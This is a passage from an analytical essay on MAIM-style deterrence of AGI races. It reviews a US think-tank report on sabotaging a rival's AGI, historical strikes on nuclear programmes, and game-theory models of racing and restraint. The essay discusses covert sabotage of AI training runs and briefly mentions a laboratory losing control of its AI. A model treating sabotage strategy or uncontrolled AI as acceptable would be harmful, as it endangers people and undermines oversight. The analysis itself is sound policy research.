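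The report proposes that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. It also calls for a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. These recommendations are more cautious than the headlines about the report, and they do not include a strike on China. The summary warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable," the same difficulty Arnold and Abecassis raise about red lines.

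The best-known passages reached the public through news articles. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." TechRadar quotes another passage that describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

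Both articles make the report sound more warlike than these quotations do. TechRadar says that Stokes proposes escalating rapidly if cyberattacks fail, and its headline says he wants to bomb Chinese data centres. Wilkins presents bombing as Stokes's "brilliant idea" for flattening the competition. Stokes does want officials to study military options. After the report came out, he said at an online event that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. If they have not yet begun, a rival has little reason to assume that the United States is ready to carry out a threat.

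The response in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was furious. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could label each other's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids as strategic threats. It also cited the author's career and CNAS's closeness to the government as reasons to worry that such ideas could become official policy.

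The article is limited evidence of what China would do. It is a newspaper commentary, not a statement of government policy, and the writer names no particular response, only reminding readers that both countries have nuclear weapons and promising that China "will not let this fantasy succeed." The article does support Wildeford and Delaney's point about what counts as normal, since the writer describes data centres as civilian infrastructure and never considers that one might contain something a rival could legitimately fear. Limited sabotage would look like aggression unless the two governments first agreed that some AI projects are not ordinary civilian ones.

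The article also suggests that public discussion of strikes has drawbacks even when nobody intends to carry them out. A Chinese official who read it would have a reason to hide and protect important data centres, which would make a later American attack less likely to succeed.

### Making AI harder to disrupt

Two proposals from RAND would encourage this kind of protection. In one, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would become more resilient by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of its AI infrastructure and by preparing the rest of society for AI-related attacks and accidents.

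Mazarr wants to recreate the certainty of retaliation, which he sees as the real source of peace in the Cold War. The United States would keep enough means of retaliating that nobody could expect to get away with an attack.

The measures lower all three parts of q. Concealment lowers d, the prospect of retaliation lowers a, and dispersal and spare capacity lower s. If they reduced d and a to 50% and s to 40%, q would fall from 45% to 10%, and the value of racing would rise from 55 to 90. A state that adopted Resilient Equilibrium would therefore be much harder to deter from racing. Mazarr intends this, because he thinks the worst thing about MAIM is its standing threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

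Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, would have a similar effect on q. They also draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and want an AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks and keep American progress going. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible. They say explicitly that the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

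Whether it is wise to give up the threat depends largely on how AI develops. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will come in many uneven steps, no single project is likely to make one state dominant, and a low q does little harm. But if AI that improves itself could do many years of research in a few months, a low q would remove one of the few checks on that process.

Resilience is also a better defence against a hostile state than against an AI system that nobody controls. Dispersed data centres would help the United States survive a Chinese attack, but they would not stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its AI. Mazarr does include work on alignment and control, and plans for detecting such accidents early, but MAIM's advocates would want a way to stop the project before the accident happened.

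Two of Mazarr's proposals conflict. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about foreign AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, both countries would see less, and each would find it harder to believe the other's promises of restraint. The strategy would be more consistent if it relied on strong defences and spare capacity, which lower s without hiding what a project is doing.

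The period before the defences are ready could be the most dangerous. If China expected q for an American project to fall from 45% to 10% once the United States finished dispersing and hardening its data centres, it would have more reason to attack beforehand than afterwards. A promise not to strike is meant to cover this period, but Mazarr himself says the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A government following his advice would do best to start early, while its rival still thought a recursion was far away and a few extra data centres looked like ordinary investment.

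## What happened when states threatened or attacked nuclear programmes?

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and states have threatened or attacked such programmes since the 1940s. If the equal-cost argument is right, threatened states should mostly have carried on until somebody stopped them. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, those that carried on should at least have become slower or more cautious. Both happened, and in Iraq an attack also seems to have made the government want the bomb more.

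### Iraq and the Osirak strike

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Israel tried sabotage first. Its agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in April 1979, and may have murdered three engineers working for the programme. Iraq continued the project, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

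Osirak was probably less dangerous than Israel feared. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraqi scientists thought the reactor could make about 2 kilograms a year, while the French estimated 4 and the Israelis 8. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq diverting any. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

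*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack had mixed effects. The attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The article describes the effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized," as quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The two accounts are compatible if the order came without the money and organisation to carry it out.

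After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in people and money, so the exact scale of the expansion is uncertain, but it was large.

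Iraq also switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, and the KGB taught it how to disguise and disperse its buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, which let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the programme continued elsewhere.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed, and was planning 1,000 more. Braut-Hegghammer judges in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Iraq's defeat in the war that followed and the inspections imposed afterwards ended the programme.

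People still disagree about how much time the strike gained. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter doubts that it caused any substantial delay, because inspections would probably have blocked the plutonium route anyway. The State Department's intelligence branch judged at the time that the raid was a temporary setback for Iraq and may have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

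Neither side of the MAIM debate gives much attention to this kind of reaction. The equal-cost calculation holds the value of success, W, fixed, but an attack can raise it. In the running example, racing is worth 10 when success is worth 100. If an attack convinces the government that only the weapon can prevent the next attack, W might rise to 200, and racing would be worth 20.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Braut-Hegghammer considered Iraq's situation unusual and warned against using it to predict the effect of attacks elsewhere, according to *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011).

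### Syria and Libya

Unlike Iraq, Syria is not known to have tried again after its reactor was destroyed. It had secretly built the reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and in 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would bring "severe blowback." Israel carried out the attack itself that September, destroying the reactor before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains.

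Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor disrupted the programme about as well as any strike could, but the threat of such a strike had already failed as a deterrent. Since 1981, Israel had maintained a policy of not letting states that seek its elimination develop weapons of mass destruction, which *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) calls the Begin doctrine. Syria knew of the doctrine and of what had happened to Osirak, but it built a reactor anyway, presumably hoping that nobody would find out.

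In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief from the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation for the difference between Syria and Iraq. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a supplier. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have a greater stake in the programme. States in between might rebuild or give up. Iraq in 1981 had little more than a reactor, but it had oil money and capable scientists, so the stage of a programme is not all that matters.

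The two strikes also bear on Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that international norms will come to accept sabotage of dangerous AI projects. Many governments condemned the attack on Osirak, and even President Ronald Reagan criticised it, but few leaders condemned the attack on al-Kibar. Attitudes may have changed in the 26 years between the strikes, but secrecy may also explain the difference, since Osirak was a declared reactor under inspection and al-Kibar was a secret one. If so, a strike on an openly run commercial data centre would be more likely to draw condemnation, as the attack on Osirak did.

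In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that Libya would give up its nuclear programme, and it soon shipped its centrifuge parts and bomb designs to the United States. The invasion of Iraq that March had made American threats more credible. But Libya was giving up very little, since the programme had failed repeatedly over three decades, as Braut-Hegghammer recounts. In return for disarming, the government escaped sanctions that had isolated it for years. In terms of the inequality, Libya had a poor chance of success and was rewarded for halting, so even the equal-cost argument would not lead us to expect defiance.

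In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave it defenceless, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson. Both had reasons to say this whether or not they believed it. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the intervention in Libya could have influenced it. The intervention was also a response to Gaddafi's treatment of a revolt and had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But that does little to reassure a government deciding whether to disarm, because it wants to survive all its disputes with the United States, including future ones.

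### Iran before the bombing

Iran offers the best evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that threats can change a determined state's methods. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted it mainly because of international pressure. Iran gave up the most incriminating work but continued to enrich uranium, which it could describe as fuel for power stations.

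Stuxnet, a computer worm that reporters and researchers have attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 of the plant's nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. It replaced them within months, and Natanz produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

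The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concluded that the Stuxnet worm slowed Iran's nuclear programme only briefly. The operation needed detailed intelligence, extensive testing and rare engineering skill. Its designers also had to keep the damage small, because large-scale destruction would have revealed the attack. A saboteur secretly corrupting an AI training run would face the same trade-off between damage and secrecy. Stuxnet was also a poor warning, because Iran could blame the damage on faulty equipment while the worm stayed hidden.

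Later sabotage seems to have provoked Iran. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. It presented the decision as a response to the explosion, but that was not the only cause. The United States had withdrawn in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited enrichment to 3.67%, and Iran had been exceeding that limit since 2019.

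Iran also spread its programme out and buried part of it. In 2009 it revealed a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. When Israel and the United States attacked in 2025, they faced several sites, one so deep that only the largest American bombs had much chance of damaging it.

Even so, Iran stopped short of building a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) studies its decisions from October 2023 to January 2025, when it already had much of what it needed. Iranian leaders concluded that flaunting the programme could invite an attack. They chose to advance their work on a weapon quietly while trying to reduce tensions abroad, rather than rush to build a bomb. The threat of attack therefore slowed Iran, but some of the work continued in secret. Being close to a bomb also did not protect Iran, since Israel struck strategic targets there.

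### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The fighting lasted 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but President Trump exaggerated when he said that the programme had been "obliterated."

Iran responded to the bombing of its nuclear sites by restricting international inspections. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Persian text of an IAEA report, gives the timeline. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures. European governments then brought back UN sanctions, and on 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that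 Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites that autumn, but not the bombed ones.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. *Israel and the US strike Iran* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes attacks on military targets, on Iran's leaders and on nuclear sites that had survived the first campaign. The most intense fighting wound down in April without a settlement.

By November 2026 nobody outside Iran could say how much of the programme was left. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the highly enriched uranium could be enough for up to ten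 bombs if Iran decided to build them.

Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and still does not know its exact location. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but it has not found that Iran is building a bomb.

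A deal looks unlikely. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. The United States wants the enriched uranium removed or diluted, but Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) quotes a senior Iranian official promising that not a particle will leave the country. On 12 November Trump suggested that no deal was needed.

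Iran's losses do not fit the equal-cost argument. Iran lost far more in the attacks than its enrichment plants, so M was well below H, yet Iran still did not comply. Its leaders may have underestimated the chance of an attack, expected one whatever they did, or thought that giving up enrichment would be an intolerable surrender. The public evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

The case is also a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, because threats can steer a state towards slower, monitored work only if that work is reasonably safe from attack. Iran was enriching uranium under near-daily inspection when Israel attacked. Another state could conclude that letting inspectors in helps an enemy choose its targets, although Israel could answer that uranium enriched to 60% has no peaceful purpose and that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the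 attack. The strikes also ended most inspections, which made any later attempt to build a bomb harder to detect.

### How often states attack, and what they achieve

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) describes a dataset that Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled of every known strike on a nuclear facility since 1941, together with cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but decided against it. Including the second group lets them compare governments that attacked with those that only considered it.

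One study found 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Only two, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, took place in peacetime, and each modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime raids were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed.

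The most successful strikes came long before the target could have built a weapon, which is also when a strike is hardest to justify legally. States relying on MAIM face the same trade-off when deciding how early to draw their red line.

States were more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or to consider it, when they had fought that state before and when it was authoritarian. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. By June 2025 this was no longer true of Israel, which had exchanged direct attacks with Iran twice in 2024.

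An earlier paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred states from attacking. Their decisions depended instead on how dangerous they thought the target would be with a bomb. If so, Wildeford and Delaney may be too quick to assume that the prospect of retaliation would restrain a frightened government. However, Fuhrmann's own case studies suggest that the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it feared the consequences. The table lists some attacks that governments considered but did not carry out.

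| Government considering a strike | Target | Period | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Built an arsenal that it has never acknowledged |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Tested bombs in 1998 |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Froze its reactor under a deal, then tested a bomb in 2006 |

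All five targets ended up with nuclear weapons. These cases show that states have often chosen to live with a rival's bomb rather than risk a war to prevent it. President Kennedy's officials, for example, discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs and even tactical nuclear weapons against China's programme, but the United States did neither. The cases don't show that strikes would have failed or succeeded, because governments may have held back where a strike was least likely to work.

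### When a threat stops a state from starting

The cases so far all concern programmes that existed. A threat might have its greatest effect earlier, by persuading governments not to start one. *Known Unknowns*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, presents a formal model of this situation. In the model, a state decides whether to make a military investment that would later greatly increase its power. Its rival, which may or may not see the investment, then decides whether to start a preventive war.

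If the rival always sees the investment, the state does not invest and peace holds, because the state knows that investing would bring on a war before it gained anything. The equal-cost inequality gives the same result if q is 100% and racing brings any extra cost. The two sides in the MAIM debate therefore disagree less about the logic of deterrence than about how close q could get to 100%.

If the rival might not detect the investment, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the weapons only once it has them. Knowing this, the rival may attack without firm evidence. Suppose the rival sees nothing suspicious but thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret programme, which would do the rival 100 units of harm if it succeeded. A war that was certain to stop any such programme would prevent an expected loss of 20. If the war itself did the rival 15 units of harm, the rival would attack,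 despite an 80% chance that there was no programme to destroy. If the war had only a 50% chance of working, it would prevent an expected loss of 10, and the rival would not attack.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear programme. MAIM's advocates want disruption to be reliable so that it deters. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that reliable disruption without good monitoring could lead to more attacks on projects that are not racing for superintelligence.

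Rivals cannot learn much from a state's denials. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, points out that Iran has always called its nuclear programme peaceful and would say the same if it wanted a bomb. AI companies will likewise describe their research as commercial whatever its purpose, and most of the time they will be right.

### Sprinting, hiding and hedging

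*Seeking the Bomb* (2022), by the political scientist Vipin Narang, describes four ways that states pursue nuclear weapons. Sprinters build openly and as fast as they can. Hiders work in secret because they fear that others would stop them. Hedgers develop much of the technology but put off the decision to build a weapon. Other states shelter behind a powerful ally that tolerates the programme, as Pakistan did in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

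Narang argues that how a state pursues the bomb depends on how urgent its security problem is, whether its domestic politics support a bomb, whether it has a protector and how easily others could stop it by force. The Soviet Union and China could sprint because attacking them would have been so dangerous. Iraq, Libya and Syria hid. Iran hid until 2003 and has mostly hedged since. Hiding has usually failed, and South Africa is the only state that Narang credits with getting the bomb that way.

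This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the threat of force affects a state's methods as well as its decision to race, and the warning from the earlier choice-of-method example that a threatened state may hide instead of slowing down. Hedging is the nuclear equivalent of slower, monitored AI development, and hiding is the equivalent of a secret recursion. But the states that threats pushed to hide or hedge were ones that others could attack at tolerable risk. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for MAIM, look much more like Narang's sprinters.

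### The cases that leave no trace

Successful deterrence is hard to see because a government that gives up the idea of a bomb early leaves no programme for historians to study. Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and fear of attack stops 12 of them before they begin. Of the 8 that start a programme, 2 give it up under threat. Someone who studied only the programmes would find that threats had failed in 6 cases out of 8, although they had worked in 14 out of 20.

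But the visible record would look the same if those 12 governments had never wanted a bomb, or had dropped the idea because it was expensive or because an ally protected them. In that case, threats would have worked in only two of eight attempts. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is true by counting programmes. They would need internal records showing that a government wanted the weapon, expected an attack and held back for that reason.

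Such records are scarce, and those available are unrepresentative. Historians know so much about Iraq because it lost a war and its regime fell. Attackers also do not choose their targets at random. Israel struck two programmes that each depended on a single reactor, so its success is weak evidence of how an attack on a larger programme would have gone.

The selection problem weakens the case against MAIM more than it strengthens the case for it. The failures in Iraq, Syria and Iran do not prove that threats rarely work, because we may not see the cases where they succeeded. But advocates of MAIM cannot count every state without a bomb as a success for deterrence. Syria, at least, knew of Israel's threat and still started a nuclear programme.

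### Where AI differs

Most of the targets were much weaker than their attackers. Iraq, Syria, Libya and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments have occasionally threatened sites in nuclear-armed countries, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, though they missed badly. But the Soviet Union, which considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, decided against it even though China had only a small arsenal. MAIM's advocates most often imagine a Chinese attack on an American project, which also has no precedent. Every strike Fuhrmann records against a state without nuclear weapons hit an authoritarian country.

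Commercial value makes AI harder to give up than highly enriched uranium. The uranium earned Iran nothing and brought it years of sanctions, whereas advanced AI earns its developers billions of dollars and can help the rest of the economy. A demand to stop would therefore have to exempt much profitable work, and a determined state could hide banned work among the exempt projects.

After the Osirak raid, France declined to rebuild the reactor, and Fuhrmann and Kreps list the loss of foreign suppliers as one way a strike can work indirectly. Chip makers could similarly stop supplying AI developers, which would especially hurt a country that cannot make the best chips itself. Most AI developers are private companies, which might be easier to frighten than governments because their lenders could withdraw if they expected missiles. But a company's government might respond by taking the project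 over and hiding it.

A short delay matters more to a fast programme, but a fast programme is also harder to find in time. Iraq had nine years between the Osirak strike and the invasion of Kuwait, so a delay of a few months made little difference. If recursive self-improvement took six months, the same delay could decide who finished first, and an attack as modest as Stuxnet might be enough. However, Israel confirmed that al-Kibar was a reactor only in 2007, after years of construction, and a saboteur would have to identify a fast AI programme much sooner.

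Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far along rivals are. If so, a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Debs and Monteiro's model supports the case for transparency but offers less support for speed, since a rival that learns of a breakthrough a week before it becomes decisive has little time to do anything except strike.

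AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear technology. After an attack on a centrifuge hall, the owner must build new centrifuges, whereas an AI developer can restore a trained model from a copy. A rival could also benefit by stealing a copy. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a company in the Netherlands in the 1970s, but Pakistan still needed years to produce a bomb. A state that stole a trained model could start using it as soon as it had enough chips.

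## What do formal models, war games and expert estimates show?

No government has yet had to decide whether to give up superintelligence under threat, so researchers have studied the choice with mathematical models, role-playing exercises and their own estimates of what China and the United States would do. The models are most relevant to the equal-cost argument, because they show when a possible loss can restrain a state.

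### A catastrophe that strikes both sides

In earlier examples, fear of losing control of AI made racing less attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference. In this model, which Tan released in December 2025 and revised the following May, two countries compete to deploy AGI. The leader deploys first, and the other country becomes the follower. Five quantities determine how well each does:

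- V is the value of the AGI if it works as intended.
- π is the chance that it does, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is what each country loses if it does not, because the catastrophe strikes both.
- I is the cost of building it.
- S is the follower's share of V, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The two countries can then expect:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

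Both lines contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

A country that must either lead or follow should therefore lead whenever this is positive, however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, I is 5 and the follower gets nothing. (These numbers are illustrative, like those in the other examples in this section.)

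| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 600 | −45 | −120 | 75 |
| 6,000 | −1,125 | −1,200 | 75 |

When D is 600 and V is between about 6 and 156, the leader expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI, but it deploys anyway because following would be worse still. Tan calls this range of V the "suicide region." If D rises to 6,000, the region extends to about 1,506. A worse catastrophe does not lower the point at which countries start to deploy, but more of those deployments are expected to do harm.

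The algebra in Tan's model resembles the equal-cost argument. When M equals H, a state loses its programme whether it halts or a rival disrupts the programme, so the loss gives it no reason to halt. Similarly, in Tan's model a country risks the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys, so the risk gives it no reason to wait. The danger of losing control can restrain a state only if its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

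A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to lead. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. With D at 600, following is now worth −180, and the advantage of leading grows from 75 to 135. With D at 6,000, that advantage grows to 675. So the countries most afraid of a catastrophe could be the most eager to race. Tan thinks that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all justified their companies' rush by claiming to be safer than their competitors.

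Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", would slow the race by itself, because it would mainly raise estimates of D. It could affect the decision by making countries think their systems are less likely to be safe, but in the example with equal safety, leading remains the better choice until π falls below 5%.

### What sabotage would change

Tan's follower can do nothing except watch the leader deploy. MAIM would give it a way to intervene, and then D no longer cancels.

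In the example with D at 600, leading is worth −45 and following −120. If a country could wait and sabotage its rival's project at no cost to itself, and successful sabotage left both countries at 0, waiting would be better than leading as long as the sabotage worked more than 62.5% of the time. With D at 6,000, it would need to work only about 6% of the time. A greater danger therefore makes waiting more attractive when a country can prevent the catastrophe by stopping its rival. This assumes that the rival would not sabotage the country's own project if the country chose to lead. The risk of such sabotage would further reduce the value of leading.

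Tan draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the destruction a war would cause is a reason not to strike. Reliable sabotage would make AI more like the nuclear case. A shorter version of Tan's argument, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, refers to the "comforting delusion that deterrence will save us." But the policy it criticises is building more chips and bigger models, which is very different from threatening to stop a rival's project.

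### Making the racing state pay, or sharing the prize

Tan's two remedies work by treating the leader and the follower differently. One is private liability, a penalty that only the leader pays. A developer would have to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI and would lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate.

In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, and the penalty must be 2D, or 1,200 in the example, to make the leader take account of both countries' losses. The written proposal is stricter, because a developer that deploys without a certificate forfeits its deposit even if nothing goes wrong. Since that penalty is certain, it could be much smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 240 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 1,200. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage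 from a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

No regulator could collect such a deposit from the United States or China against its will. Punishment by a rival could have the same effect, since it would also fall only on the state that raced. In the example, leading is worth 75 more than following, so an expected punishment of more than 75 would make following the better choice, whatever the size of D. This supports the point that MAIM needs to threaten more than the loss of the programme. However, the rival would have to be able to punish a country that had just deployed AGI, and Tan assumes that such a country would dominate everyone else.

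The other remedy is to share the value of AGI. If the follower were sure of getting half, neither country would gain by going first. In the example with D at 600, a share of about 49% is enough to eliminate the suicide region. That is a very large share to promise a rival, and the leader would have to hand it over when nobody could force it to. But even a smaller share would make halting more valuable. The simplest equal-cost argument excludes this possibility because it rests on the assumption that a state gets nothing in return for halting.

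In Tan's model, monitoring helps only during part of the race. When the leader sees that its rival is years away from AGI, it has time to slow down and work on safety. But when the country that is behind sees that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants governments to combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### When restraint becomes stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are more hopeful about the effect of shared danger. In their RAND model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to safety. One country always gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B.

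If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both suffer a loss of c if either of them accelerates. Accelerating while the rival holds back therefore changes a country's expected payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If this is positive, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, neither wants to abandon mutual restraint.

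The model is often easier to satisfy than its summary suggests, which compares c with the whole first-mover advantage. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, but accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by only 20 percentage points. It therefore gains 16 on average, and any c above 16 makes restraint stable. If c is 30, a country can expect these payoffs:

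| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

A country should hold back if its rival does, and accelerate if its rival does. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure.

The table also shows why Tan reaches a different conclusion. If the rival accelerates, both of the country's payoffs include the loss of 30, so c cancels just as D does in Tan's model. If the rival holds back, the country suffers the loss only if it accelerates, so c gives it a reason to hold back too. Tan's explanation is that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default.

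But a race that has begun can still stop if each side would slow down when the other did. A country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. In the example, restraint is better if that chance is above 16/c, which is about 53% when c is 30 and 10% when c is 160. So the greater the shared danger, the less confident a country has to be that its rival will hold back. But if it is certain that its rival will race, no danger is great enough to make restraint the better choice. Tan's model in effect assumes that certainty.

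MAIM's advocates could use this result because they want each state to expect that others will stop its rival if the rival refuses to stop, which would make holding back safer. The model also matters for the equal-cost argument because it confirms that the value of halting depends on what the rival does next.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way. This assumption matters because if China put c at 10 in the example, it would accelerate whatever the United States did. An American government that knew this would accelerate too, even if it put c at 30. Private warnings from American scientists to their own government would do little to stop a race unless Chinese leaders also believed them. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for the two countries to share information about the risks and verify each other's pace.

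They also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until somebody develops AGI, earning returns from ordinary AI between rounds. Restraint is easier to sustain when the baseline pace earns higher returns than accelerating and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose c is only 10, so that accelerating is worth 6 more than restraint if AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI each round, restraint is stable if the baseline pace earns at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating. With a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 6 more. If companies instead make more money by moving fast, as their behaviour suggests they expect, these returns will encourage racing.

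Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival does. That threat deters much less as AGI approaches, because the race ends when one of them gets it. An agreement to hold back may therefore be easiest to reach while AGI still looks distant, even though governments then have the least reason to think they need one.

### When sabotage is the best move

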